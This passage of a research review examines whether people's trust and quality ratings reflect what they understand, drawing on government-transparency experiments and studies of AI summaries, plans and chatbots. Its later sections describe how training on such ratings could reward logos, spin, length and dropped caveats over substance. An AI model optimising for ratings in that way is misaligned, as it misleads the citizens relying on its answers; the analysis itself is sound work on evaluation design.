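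The trust scale's nine questions were meant to measure competence, benevolence and honesty separately, but people who gave a high mark on one question tended to give high marks on all of them, and a statistical analysis found a single underlying factor. Participants seem to have formed one general impression of the regulator and used it to answer every question. A developer who asks raters to score an answer's candour separately from its clarity could easily have the same problem.

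### A small average effect

Wang and Guan (2022), in *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?*, combined 436 results from 49 studies of transparency and trust in government. On average, transparency was associated with more trust (effect size 0.13).

Researchers usually report effects like this as either a correlation or a difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual ratings spread. If 0.13 is a correlation, transparency accounts for less than 2% of the variation in trust (0.13² is about 0.017). If it is a difference in standard deviations, a randomly chosen person who saw the more transparent material would be more trusting than one who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if transparency made no difference. The effect is small either way. A government might still value it across millions of people, but one reader's trust rating is very weak evidence of how transparent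 the text was.

The effect of transparency on trust was weaker when people got the information through a computer and when it concerned how government makes decisions. A chatbot's account of how officials treat late applications would probably meet both conditions, although *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* is about government transparency in general. The effect also varied nonlinearly with the amount of transparency and with its "colour", a term in this literature for how favourable a picture the information gives.

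Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen reached a consistent conclusion in their earlier review, finding transparency better at increasing participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption than at building trust.

### Why surveys are more favourable than experiments

Such an average depends heavily on which studies it includes. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed 46 studies. Of these, 32 were cross-sectional, meaning they compared people or places at one point in time without assigning anyone a text to read. In 20 of the 46, the researchers measured transparency and trust using the same source, typically one questionnaire that asked people how transparent the government was and how much they trusted it.

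A cheerful person may give high marks for both openness and trust, and a gloomy person low marks for both. The two measures then rise and fall together even if openness has no effect on trust, a problem known as common-source bias. Only one of the 20 studies had taken a recommended precaution against it, and Ripamonti excluded the other 19. About 90% of those had found that transparency increased trust, and none that it reduced trust.

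The remaining studies were much less encouraging. Of the 13 cross-sectional studies, five found a positive effect, four a mixed one, three a negative one and one no effect. The 14 experiments, including one natural experiment, had almost the same results, with five positive, four mixed, three negative and two showing no effect. The gap between surveys and experiments therefore seems to come largely from the same-source questionnaires, although this count ignores the studies' size and quality.

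The bias also matters for AI evaluation. If a developer asks the same raters whether an answer was transparent and whether they learned something from it, the two ratings will probably agree, but this won't show that the raters learned anything.

Even with separate sources, it can be unclear what causes what. One cross-country study in Ripamonti's review found less trust in national governments with more open budgets, but distrusted governments may publish more to try to improve their standing. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides who sees what. But they usually measure a reaction to one short text, so they can't show what happens over ten years if officials behave better because outsiders can see their records.

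### What readers already know and believe

An effect near zero can also be the average of different reactions. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2016), in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, described an experiment with 570 people and three versions of a government website about air pollution. The control version had only general information. The "low transparency" version gave outdated results that were hard to understand, and the "high transparency" version gave timely, accessible results. All the information was fairly favourable to the government.

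Neither version of the site changed the views of people who said they already knew a lot. Among those who said they knew little, the low-transparency site reduced the government's perceived competence, whether or not they tended to trust government in general. The high-transparency site improved perceived benevolence, but only among people who both knew little and tended to distrust government. Ratings of honesty did not change in any group. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer suggest that people with prior knowledge judge a public body by what they already know, so new information persuades them less. However, participants rated their own knowledge, and some who claimed to know a lot may have overestimated it.

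This fits the conclusion of Grimmelikhuijsen's dissertation, *Transparency and trust* (2012), which drew on three experiments and called transparency a "hygiene factor". In research on job satisfaction, that means something that annoys people when missing but doesn't please them much when present, like clean toilets at work. According to the dissertation, transparency does not raise trust, but trust can fall if people are disappointed by how open the government is. The rise in benevolence among distrustful people with little knowledge is a narrow exception.

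Prior trust had the opposite effect in an Irish experiment that Ripamonti summarises. Detailed information about the government's handling of the pandemic increased trust among people who already had a lot of it and decreased it among people who had little. The Dutch website had presented mostly good news about a less heated subject, which may be why its distrustful readers were pleasantly surprised and the Irish ones were not. In preference training, raters who trust government and raters who don't could therefore reward different answers to the same question, even if both groups learned the same facts from them.

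Perhaps people react badly to particular documents but value the right to see them. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, tested this idea in two survey experiments with American adults. They told participants about the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies, or about the existence of open government data, without showing them any government records. They expected this information to increase trust.

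Reading about the Act did not increase trust in either experiment. In one, people who read about it trusted the government slightly less than the comparison groups did. In the other, none of the three texts, two about the Act and one about data.gov, the federal open-data site, measurably changed trust. These results count against the theory that openness builds trust by signalling that a public body has nothing to hide, because participants read about the openness and did not trust the government more. They may have already known about these rights, or the mention of requesting records may have made them think of secrecy.

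Knowing about such a right can still be useful. If a chatbot told the woman with the late heating-grant application that she could ask the office for its internal guidance on "good cause", she could use that guidance to argue her case, though her rating of her trust in the office might not change.

### Giving reasons

Experiments support giving reasons for a decision more consistently than they support openness in general. In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) gave participants short fictional accounts of a school adopting new rules of conduct. Some accounts explained why the school had chosen the rules, and some also described the deliberations. Participants were more willing to accept the procedure when they were told the reasons for the decision.

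When a decision was made in a closed meeting, explaining it carefully afterwards could considerably increase people's acceptance of it. Full openness worked better than this only when the deliberations came close to a democratic ideal of respectful, rational argument. Real meetings often fall short of that ideal, which may be why, in a Dutch experiment that Ripamonti reviews, people who received word-for-word transcripts of a local council's deliberations trusted the council less.

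The effect of transparency on trust also depends on the subject of the decision. An earlier Swedish experiment by Jenny de Fine Licht found that information about how officials set priorities in public health care weakened trust. *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (de Fine Licht, 2014) found that such information had no significant effect on trust in culture and leisure or in traffic safety. People may find it more disturbing to read about officials rationing treatment than funding a sports hall.

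People's acceptance of a decision is also a weak test of the reasons given for it. A reason given afterwards may not be the real one, and participants reading a fictional account cannot check. If an experiment had measured only acceptance, the British Treasury's misleading value-for-money argument for public-private partnerships would probably have counted as a success.

Researchers have run similar experiments on automated decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, separated two parts of algorithmic transparency, accessibility (people can access the algorithm) and explainability (people get an understandable account of why it produced its result). Participants read about either a refused visa, where the official had little discretion, or suspected welfare fraud, where the official had a lot.

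Explainability increased trust more than accessibility did. It also increased trust in the human official to some extent, not only in the algorithm. But the effects differed between the visa and welfare cases, so they may not carry over to other kinds of decision. This comparison roughly matches Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency, with trust as the outcome. It does not establish that people who received explanations understood the decision better.

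Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated Grimmelikhuijsen's study and published the results in *Public Administration*. They too found that explanations increased trust, which they took as a sign that the effect holds across cultures. Unlike Grimmelikhuijsen, they found that accessibility also mattered, so the FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online record of replication attempts, lists the outcome as mixed. The effect of explanations is now the better supported of the two findings, but it would be premature to tell agencies that publishing their algorithms does nothing for trust.

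*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest of these experiments to a chatbot, using a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to give citizens recommendations. In the first study, 717 people saw a recommendation with no explanation, an explanation of the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. Any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second study, with 1,005 people, examined explanations that told citizens specifically what to do to get the result they wanted.

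Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues concluded that explanations of any form increase trust, and suggested that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, "regardless of the nature of this explanation". If that is right, a developer can infer from a trust rating that an answer contains an explanation, but not whether the explanation is good. People also acted on their trust, which helps them if the recommendation is right and harms them if it is wrong. Research by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, suggests a similar danger in credit decisions, where consumers may welcome extra information about an algorithm that makes them worse at challenging its errors.

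### Symbols in place of substance

*Can Government Public Communications Elicit Undue Trust?* (Alon-Barkat, 2019) varied both the quality of the government's proposals and their presentation, which none of these studies did. The experiment used strong and weak versions of two plans from Israel's Environmental Protection Ministry, one to reduce air pollution around Haifa and one to reduce household waste. The strong air-pollution plan would increase supervision of polluting factories and reduce diesel smoke from vehicles. The weak one would decrease supervision of the factories and tell the public more about the ministry's efforts to improve the air.

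Each of the 859 participants read one strong plan and one weak one on different subjects. Roughly a third saw pages with the ministry's real logo, its green colour scheme and pictures of two well-known comedians from its advertising campaigns. Another group saw an invented logo, a blue colour scheme and unfamiliar faces. The last group saw plain black-and-white pages. Participants then answered six questions about their trust in each plan, on a scale from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from Alon-Barkat's regression results.

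| Appearance of the page | Trust in strong plan | Trust in weak plan | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 4.41 | 3.65 | 0.76 |
| Invented logo, unfamiliar faces | 4.55 | 3.95 | 0.60 |
| Real logo, well-known comedians | 4.58 | 4.20 | 0.38 |

The real symbols raised trust in the weak plans by 0.55 points and in the strong plans by only 0.17, an increase too small to rule out chance. Participants still preferred the strong plans, but the gap between the two was half as wide. Even the invented symbols raised trust somewhat on average, which suggests that a designed page has some advantage over a plain one regardless of what is on it.

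Alon-Barkat also gave participants a short memory test on the last plan they had read. The test listed four measures, two of them from the plan, and deducted marks for wrong choices. Of the people who saw the real symbols, 57% scored zero, compared with 44% of those who saw plain pages. Those who saw the symbols also spent less time reading. Alon-Barkat argues that pleasant, familiar symbols distract people and put them in a good mood, so they examine the argument less closely. This resembles Nguyen's idea that a sense of clarity acts as a signal to stop thinking, though here the signal comes from a logo or a face.

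The distraction can explain only part of the effect, since Alon-Barkat estimates that shorter reading time accounted for about 19% of the extra trust in weak plans compared with plain pages. Much of the rest may come from people transferring their good feeling about the symbols to the plan. An earlier experiment, Alon-Barkat and Gilad's *Compensating for poor performance with promotional symbols* (2017), supports this possibility. It found that cartoon figures from the campaigns of Israel's state-owned electricity company increased trust in the company, even among customers who had been through long power cuts.

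The ministry experiment tested the logo, colour and comedians together, so we can't tell which of them caused the effect. It also concerned future plans in which most participants had little at stake, and someone asking about her own grant may read more carefully. A chatbot's answer usually doesn't feature a celebrity. It may have a warm greeting, a neat layout and links to an official site, which could have a similar effect, but that needs to be tested separately.

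### Trust without knowledge

In the Dutch study of regulators, trust was more common than knowledge. Before the experiment began, 62.8% of participants agreed that the financial regulator did its job well, but only 27.8% said they had a reasonably good idea of what it did. Even if everyone in the smaller group trusted the regulator, at least 35% of participants trusted it without claiming to have a good idea of its work. This can be reasonable, because people have to rely on institutions they can't inspect, and a regulator's general reputation is some evidence of how well it does its job. But it means that trust in a regulator is a poor measure of how much people know about it.

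Trust can also rise because people have learned something. In an American study in Ripamonti's review, researchers mailed people their Social Security statements. Recipients learned more about the system and then became more confident that it would pay their pensions. If the statements were accurate, this increase in trust had a factual basis, unlike the increase from the comedians' pictures.

A fall in trust may be just as well founded. In an experiment in Argentina, citizens who were told that their local government had missed its targets expressed less trust than those told it had met them, as one would expect. A South Korean experiment found that bad results on identity theft reduced trust and that good results had no significant effect. This suggests that people react more strongly to bad news, but not that they were wrong to react. The essay *Between too much and too little* argues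 more generally that people overrate trust in government as a good in itself, and that distrust was sometimes the healthiest response when political leaders played down the pandemic.

A candid message can produce less trust than a positive one, even when the facts are the same. In a 2011 experiment, Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch participants messages about the results of an environmental policy with different amounts of spin, ranging from very positive to positive to slightly balanced. The slightly balanced message produced less trust than the other two. The experiment had no control group, so it isn't clear whether balance lowered trust or spin raised it. Either way, a public body that wanted higher ratings would have chosen spin. Other experiments show that admitting uncertainty does not always reduce trust, and that the effect depends on the wording.

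### Trust as a training target

If a developer trained a model to write pages like the Israeli ministry's and used readers' trust as the reward, improving a weak plan on a plain page would raise the reward by 0.76 points. Adding the logo and the comedians instead would be easier and would raise it by 0.55, almost three quarters as much. With the logo and comedians already on the page, a better plan would add only 0.38, half as much as on the plain page.

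Preference training uses side-by-side comparisons, which could help because a weak plan may look worse beside a strong one than it does alone. Alon-Barkat's participants rated each plan separately, and the two plans were on different subjects. Comparison would help less with omissions like the one in answer A, which are harder to spot than the flaw in a plan to clean the air by supervising factories less.

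A developer would also have to decide whether to ask people about their trust in the public body or in the answer. Most of these experiments measured trust in a public body or its policy, but a trustworthy answer can lower that trust. For example, Answer B's remark that offices differ in how much proof they want might well make the woman from the hospital think less of the grant office. If the reward depended on her trust in the office, training would penalize the remark. Asking about trust in the answer avoids this conflict, but the police experiment suggests that people may give an answer credit for including an explanation, whatever the explanation contains.

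Trust ratings could still be useful if the developer looked at whether they followed quality instead of how high they were. In Alon-Barkat's experiment, the useful measure is how much more readers trusted the strong plans than the weak ones, and the real symbols made the pages worse by that measure. A developer could show readers correct and faulty answers in each style and reward the style that best helped them tell the two apart. Someone who knew the rules would have to sort the answers first. The developer could also use that person's knowledge to test readers directly, by asking them what the rule is and what they would do next.

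## Experiments that measure both ratings and understanding

In several experiments, people rated a text and also took a test on it or used it to complete a task. Most of the texts are about medicine, court rulings or puzzles, and only a few concern dealings with public bodies. The experiments can still show whether readers' ratings are a good guide to what they learn.

### Medical summaries with similar ratings

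Many medical publishers require a plain-language summary of each study for people without medical training. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write six summaries for each of 50 research abstracts that already had a human-written one. They told it to aim for simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the source in four of the six, all four qualities in another, and none in particular in the last. The 150 readers, recruited through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, had no medical training and did not know who had written the summary they read.

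Readers of every version answered the same three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers had done the study, how they had done it and what they had found. Readers then rated from 1 to 5 how easy and how well organised the summary was. Next, they wrote down what they remembered without being able to see the summary. Finally, they saw it beside the original abstract and rated how informative and faithful it was and whether it supplied useful background.

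The ratings were much the same for both kinds of summary. None of the GPT-4 versions scored significantly higher than the human one on any of the five ratings, and only one scored significantly lower, on background. But readers answered the multiple-choice questions significantly better after the human-written summaries. The amount they could recall did not differ significantly. Readability formulas, which use such things as sentence length and syllable counts, would have predicted the opposite result on the questions, since all six GPT-4 versions scored as easier to read.

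GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models summarise medical research. It is more useful as evidence about ratings, because readers understood one kind of summary better but their ratings did not reflect the difference.

The ratings did contain some information about individual readers. Guo and colleagues fitted a model that predicts test scores from one rating at a time, allowing for differences between readers and between abstracts:

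test score = constant + b × rating + reader's usual level + abstract's difficulty + chance

Here the rating is in standard deviations. In the stricter of two versions of the data, b ranged from 0.037 for simplicity to 0.048 for faithfulness, and all five values were statistically significant. If the test score runs from 0 to 1, a rating one standard deviation higher goes with a score about four percentage points higher, or roughly one extra correct answer for every eight summaries with three questions each.

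These two findings can both be true. In an invented example, suppose readers who understand a human summary rate it 4.5 on average and those who don't rate it 4.0. GPT-4's summary is a little smoother, so readers who understand it rate it 4.6 and those who don't rate it 4.1. If 70% of readers understand the human summary and 50% understand GPT-4's, both summaries average 4.35. For either summary, a higher rating is a sign that the reader understood it, but the two averages are equal even though far fewer readers understood GPT-4's. Preference training relies on this kind of comparison between texts.

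Even the weak link between ratings and scores may overstate how well ratings reflect understanding. Readers rated how easy the summary was just after attempting the questions, so anyone who had struggled had a reason to rate it lower. People who rate AI answers for training do not usually take a test first, so their ratings may reflect understanding even less.

The data also had a serious quality problem. Of 1,346 complete responses, only 459 (34%) passed the strict checks. The researchers kept only responses with completion times in the middle half, so at most half could pass. Even so, nearly a third of those responses failed a simple question about the summary's main topic. About half of the people who called themselves experts on a topic got all three comprehension questions wrong, compared with one in eight of the other readers. Guo and colleagues suggest overconfidence as the reason,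 but careless clicking would produce much the same results.

The comparison between human and GPT-4 summaries used all 1,346 responses, including the careless ones. Careless responses usually hide a difference rather than create one, so the human summaries' advantage on the test is probably real. But they could also have hidden a difference in the ratings, so the finding that readers rated the summaries alike is weaker than the test result.

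### Choosing the more helpful plan

Each of those readers saw only one version of a summary, and might have noticed more by comparing two, as raters do in preference training. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested this with 126 people and 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. For each question, language models had written two plans that guided people towards the answer without revealing it.

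Participants looked at two plans for answering a question and chose the one they expected to help them more. The software then gave them one of the two at random, regardless of their choice, and showed it one step at a time beside a calculator or a search engine. They had three minutes to find the answer. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to follow a plan.

A plan counted as helpful if people solved the question accurately and quickly with it. A plan that happened to go to strong solvers would look better than it was, so the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its formula for accuracy resembles the Bradley–Terry model:

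P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. A similar formula covers the time people took when they answered correctly. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower β is the more helpful. The table gives the share of questions on which each method picked that plan, where a coin toss would score 50%.

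| Method of choosing a plan | Maths | Trivia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants' preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent that followed the plan | 57.3% | 62.7% |

These figures probably understate people's judgement. There were 600 plans and 4,388 attempts, or about seven attempts per plan, so the researchers must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful. Even a perfect judge would disagree with those labels. If a share q of the labels is right and people pick the truly better plan with probability p, the expected agreement is

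pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

assuming the two kinds of error are unrelated. Nobody knows q, but if it were 0.75, the observed 55.7% for trivia would correspond to p of about 61%, and the 52% for maths to about 54%. People would then be somewhat better judges than the table suggests, though still poor ones.

The software assigned plans at random, so some people followed the plan they had chosen and others the plan they had rejected. They were about equally accurate and fast either way, a result that does not depend on the labels. This counts against the idea that people need different kinds of help and each know which kind suits them.

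The researchers also reviewed all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. Some flaws appeared only when people followed the plans. For example, participants had to find which country the sport played by the Auckland Aces comes from. Most people preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but a participant who tried it landed on an irrelevant page. Everyone who followed the other plan, which used two smaller searches, got the right answer.

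In other cases people seem to have chosen the familiar method. A maths question gave a basketball player's points over 15 games and asked how many three-pointers she averaged per game. Most people preferred a plan that totalled everything and divided at the end. Only 30% of those who used it were right at the first attempt, while everyone who used the plan that began by dividing was right.

Balepur and colleagues then examined 100 failures by people and the AI agent when using the least helpful plans. Most happened because the person or agent carried out a correct step badly, and few because the step itself was wrong. Advice to citizens could fail in the same way. For example, "Explain your good cause" is a correct instruction for a late heating-grant application, but an applicant who doesn't know what the office needs to know may explain the wrong things.

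Researchers could run this experiment because participants can answer maths and trivia questions in three minutes. Such questions are very different from administrative law, and a clumsy search step is a different kind of fault from leaving out an exception to a rule. But participants were choosing help for a task they were about to do themselves, with some reward for doing it well, so they had more reason to take care than people paid to rate answers to other people's questions.

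### Texts that improved both

*Translating Legalese* (Ash, Kesari and colleagues, 2024) found that ratings and understanding rose together. In July 2023, 120 people each read about five of 15 prominent US Supreme Court cases, on subjects such as abortion, trade unions and police searches. For each case, they received at random either a summary by legal professionals from the website Justia or a GPT-4 summary written for readers aged about twelve.

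Readers answered two questions per case. One asked for the area of law, and 96% answered correctly, so it was too easy to show a difference between the summaries. The other asked which way the court had ruled, for example for or against collective bargaining. About 80% answered it correctly after reading the AI summary. The overall average was 74%, which implies roughly 68% after the Justia summary if each kind of summary accounted for about half the answers. Guessing would have produced 50%.

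Readers also rated the AI summaries more highly. More readers thought the level of detail was right and the main points were clear, and more would have sent the text to a friend. People without a degree favoured the AI summaries most on clarity and on willingness to share.

The difficulty of the Justia summaries probably explains much of the contrast with the medical study. On the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text, the AI summaries scored about 65 (plain English) and Justia's about 30 (suited to university graduates). The human-written medical summaries were already meant for lay readers. Readers can tell when a text is too difficult, so making it easier should improve both their ratings and their test scores. If both texts are easy to read, the remaining differences are harder to notice.

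Two questions per case are a limited test, however, because they could show whether readers grasped the outcome but not whether they knew its limits. Ash and colleagues acknowledge that simplification loses detail that lawyers may care about. They developed their instructions over several rounds, and a legal professional read every summary, so the result doesn't show what a chatbot would do unsupervised. They also told GPT-4 to persuade readers to agree with the ruling, which may have made the outcome easier to identify.

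A test of a redesigned government document had more mixed results. The Social Security Administration, which runs the US public pension system, gives workers a statement of the benefits they can expect. It cut the statement from four pages to two and replaced figures for three retirement ages with a graph covering every age from 62 to 70. Perez-Arce and Rabinovich (2022), in *The Impacts of the Social Security Statement Redesign on People's Knowledge*, randomly showed people the old or new version, tested them on the rules and asked them to rate the statement's clarity from 0 to 10. They ran the experiment with users of the survey site Prolific and again with a nationally representative panel.

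| | Prolific users | National panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,491 | 2,323 |
| Correct answers with old statement | 10.15 of 14 | 6.84 of 9 |
| Extra correct answers with new statement | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Effect on clarity rating | +0.23 | No significant effect |

Both groups learned more from the new statement. Among Prolific users, the largest gain was on how the agency calculates benefits, where correct answers rose from 36% to 48%. In the panel, it was on whether people must claim their pension as soon as they retire, where correct answers rose from 68% to 74%. But the panel did not rate the new statement as significantly clearer, so its ratings alone would have given little reason to adopt it.

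A month later, the panel rated their own knowledge, and the researchers found no difference between the groups. They could not tell whether people had forgotten what they learned or the self-ratings had failed to detect it.

Knowing more did not clearly lead to better plans either. People who saw the new statement intended, on average, to claim their pensions slightly earlier, though this effect had also disappeared a month later. Other research suggests that many Americans already claim too early. The graph may have drawn attention away from the later ages that the old statement highlighted. A test of knowledge and a test of decisions can therefore give different results for the same document.

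### Personalised summaries and their costs

A chatbot can also adapt its explanation to the person asking. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 50 lay readers, using research summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Each person read three summaries written by experts. For three other studies, they asked a chatbot running GPT-5.2 at least three questions and then received a summary that drew on the conversation.

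The average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones, a difference of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). Of the 50 readers, 27 did better with personalised summaries and 13 did worse. All nine quality ratings rose too, by an average of 0.29 points on a five-point scale. The largest increase, from 3.82 to 4.27, was for explaining unfamiliar concepts.

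Average ratings and average comprehension both rose, but people who gave higher ratings did not tend to understand more. The correlations between ratings and comprehension were all between −0.08 and 0.08. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that perceived quality does not reflect understanding, but 50 people are too few to establish that. With a measured correlation of 0.08, the true figure could plausibly be between about −0.2 and 0.35. The correlations also compare different people, some of whom give high marks to everything.

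Everyone read the expert summaries first, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Readers may also have learned from the conversation before they saw the summary, and the two kinds of summary differed in length and style. The result is better evidence for the combination of questions and tailored text than for personalisation alone.

Personalisation also had drawbacks, which the researchers measured in separate automated tests of five models. GPT-5.2's score for the factual accuracy of the explanations it added fell from 0.64 without personalisation to 0.51 when it had the reader's profile. Its score for faithfulness to the original abstract fell from 0.98 to 0.95. GPT-5.2 also did the scoring, and it checked the added explanations against five excerpts from the medical literature, so an explanation could score lower because the excerpts didn't cover it. Most tests produced no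 summaries that reinforced a bias about a protected group, but 6.5% of summaries did so for one small model that received the reader's profile as a first-person story.

In the experiment with people, participants rated how faithful the summaries seemed and gave the personalised ones higher marks than the expert ones, 4.28 against 4.05. The automated tests used different summaries and a different baseline, so the two results do not prove that readers rewarded errors, but they suggest that a developer who personalises answers should check the facts separately and not rely on readers to notice a decline in faithfulness.

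### Access to a government chatbot

The trial closest to a citizen's dealings with a public body comes from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that runs experiments on public policy. Its *AI chatbots in public services* (2023) describes how about 5,000 UK adults used government web pages to deal with two problems. In one, a landlord wanted to raise the rent by 35% three months into a one-year tenancy. In the other, a child had constipation. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions on each problem, including whether the landlord needed their agreement and what they should do next.

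One group had only the web page. Four other groups also had a chatbot, built on an OpenAI model and told to answer from that page. The basic bot popped up in a corner, as did the cartoon bot, which featured a character called Arthur. The whole-page bot filled the top of the screen. The "transparent" bot looked like the whole-page one, but its opening message explained how it was programmed and warned about the limits of AI advice.

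| | No bot | Basic | Cartoon | Whole page | Transparent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,090 | 1,026 | 1,014 | 975 | 914 |
| Called the information easy to follow | 90% | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% |
| Trusted the information | 92% | 92% | 92% | 90% | 89% |
| Felt confident in their answers | 78% | 79% | 77% | 76% | 75% |
| Did not find the task challenging | 62% | 67% | 64% | 69% | 68% |
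| Supported government use of AI for such tasks | 63% | 75% | 72% | 77% | 77% |

Overall, people with access to a chatbot answered slightly less accurately than people without one, but they were more likely to say the task was not challenging and much more likely to want the government to use AI for such tasks. Their other ratings were less misleading, as confidence in their own answers hardly changed and was, if anything, a little lower with the two large chatbots.

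BIT reviewed the conversations and found no inaccurate information, so the bots' answers do not seem to have caused the lower accuracy. BIT suggests the bots distracted people, because the page was short and clear and they needed no help with it. A chatbot might help more with a harder problem, such as interpreting the tax code.

The opening message of the transparent bot made little difference. On every question in the table, the answers for that bot were within one percentage point of those for the whole-page bot, and trust in AI was about the same. The message described the tool in general and gave no information about the tenancy rules or what was uncertain in the tenant's case, so comparing the two bots does not test disclosure as defined here.

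About 40% of the people who had a chatbot sent it a message, and they scored higher than those who did not. This doesn't show that the chatbot helped them, because BIT randomly assigned who saw a chatbot but participants chose whether to use it. Careful people may have been more likely to use it.

Comparing people who use a chatbot with people who don't can be misleading. Suppose 40% of people are careful and average 5 out of 6 without a chatbot, while the rest average 4, so the whole group averages 4.4. Now suppose everyone is given a chatbot, only the careful people use it, and the distraction of having it lowers everyone's score by 0.1 points. Users then average 4.9 and non-users 3.9, so using the chatbot appears to raise scores by a whole point. The chatbot has in fact lowered the group's average to 4.3, which is visible only when the whole group is compared with a group that had no chatbot.

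The study of Social Security statements in Ripamonti's review has a similar difficulty. In *Trusting What You Know*, Cook, Jacobs and Kim made use of the agency's mailing schedule. Starting in October 1999, the agency mailed each person a statement three months before their birthday. When Gallup surveyed people that winter, the agency had already sent statements to those born in January and February but not to those born from April onwards. Birth month should have nothing to do with knowledge of pensions, so comparing the two groups is almost as good as an experiment.

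Being on the early mailing list slightly raised people's confidence that their pension would be there when they retired (a standardised effect of 0.10). The effect on their knowledge was 0.05, too small to rule out chance. Knowledge rose clearly only among people who said they had received a statement (an effect of 0.17).

Although the early mailing covered only 16% of people, 27% said they remembered getting a statement. Those who remembered one were also more likely to be well educated, well off, and close to retirement or living with a pensioner. Cook and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but people who remember official letters may differ in other ways too. It is safer to conclude that the mailing raised confidence and may have raised knowledge. With so few people on the early list, the survey could easily have missed a small gain in knowledge.

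### Confidence and actual understanding

Other public administration experiments found clearer gains in understanding. Bocconi University's *When policy transparency pays* describes one by Gregory Porumbescu, Maria Cucciniello and two colleagues, in which more transparency about a policy helped people understand it. Whether that understanding made them more willing to comply depended on the policy area.

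Porumbescu, Belle and colleagues (2019), in *Does Transparency Lead To Coproduction?*, studied 836 Americans and found that transparency affected their engagement only through its effect on their understanding. If that holds more widely, a public body that wants people to act on its information gains little from seeming open unless people also understand that information. Participants also understood positively framed information better than negatively framed information, contrary to the researchers' predictions. An agency may therefore have to work harder to explain a refusal or a penalty than a new benefit.

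People may also act on understanding they only think they have. Langella, Anessi-Pessina and colleagues (2023), in *Financial reporting transparency, citizens' understanding, and public participation*, tested explanations of government financial information. Participation was highest among people who felt they understood the information best but actually understood it least. A council that judged its reports by how many confident citizens took part would have overestimated what those citizens knew.

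AI explanations can produce similar overconfidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people multiple-choice questions, some at professional level, with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants lacked the expertise to answer the questions themselves, so they had to judge largely by the explanation, much as a citizen does when asking about an unfamiliar rule.

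The researchers compared people's estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Participants did not see these figures. The calibration gap compares how well the two kinds of confidence match the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap compares how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Citizens need both calibration and discrimination, because someone who gives every answer an 80% chance of being right is well calibrated if 80% of them are right, but cannot tell which ones to check.

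People tended to overestimate how often the answers were correct when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both problems lessened when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect each model's internal confidence.

The size of the overestimate may not carry over to everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models were therefore right only 50% to 63% of the time, and people used to better answers would expect too much of them. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the effect of length, which comes from comparing longer explanations with shorter ones.

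Participants in the planning experiment tended to prefer short plans, but they were choosing instructions they would have to follow. The people who trusted long explanations were deciding whether to believe an answer. A rater who will never fill in the form is more like the people judging explanations, and may see a long answer as thorough when the applicant would find it a burden.

### When ratings follow understanding

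Ratings are most likely to reflect understanding when readers can notice what is wrong with a text. People who struggled through a lawyer's summary knew they were struggling, so ratings could help an agency find pages that are too hard to read. Ratings are much less likely to reveal the problem with answer A about the heating grant, because its reader does not notice that anything is missing.

Taking a test before giving a rating does not seem to be enough to make ratings reflect understanding. In both experiments with medical summaries, readers answered questions first, but the link between their ratings and their comprehension was weak in one and undetectable in the other. Readers can answer a question without finding out that they got it wrong.

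Collecting more ratings would not solve the problem either. Averaging over many people removes chance differences between them, but not mistakes that most of them share. In the invented example with the two medical summaries, a million readers would still give both an average of 4.35. A developer could use that many ratings to build a reward model that predicts ratings very precisely but does not measure understanding.

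Testing people on every answer would be slow and expensive, so developers may want an automatic substitute. Guo and colleagues tried ten automatic measures on their summaries. In the stricter data, only one, QAEval, had a significant link with readers' test scores. QAEval generates questions from a reference text and checks whether a program can find the answers in the new summary. The link was weak, with a coefficient of 0.039, about the same as those for the readers' own ratings. Like the CitizenQuery score, QAEval cannot detect that a summary omits an exception if the reference omits it too.

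## How readers respond when an answer admits uncertainty or discretion

Answer B's caveat to the heating-grant applicant, that "acceptance isn't certain", was true and useful. Many scientists, experts and journalists fear that audiences respond badly to such caveats. If they are right, raters will mark answers down for including caveats, and training a model on those ratings will tend to remove them.

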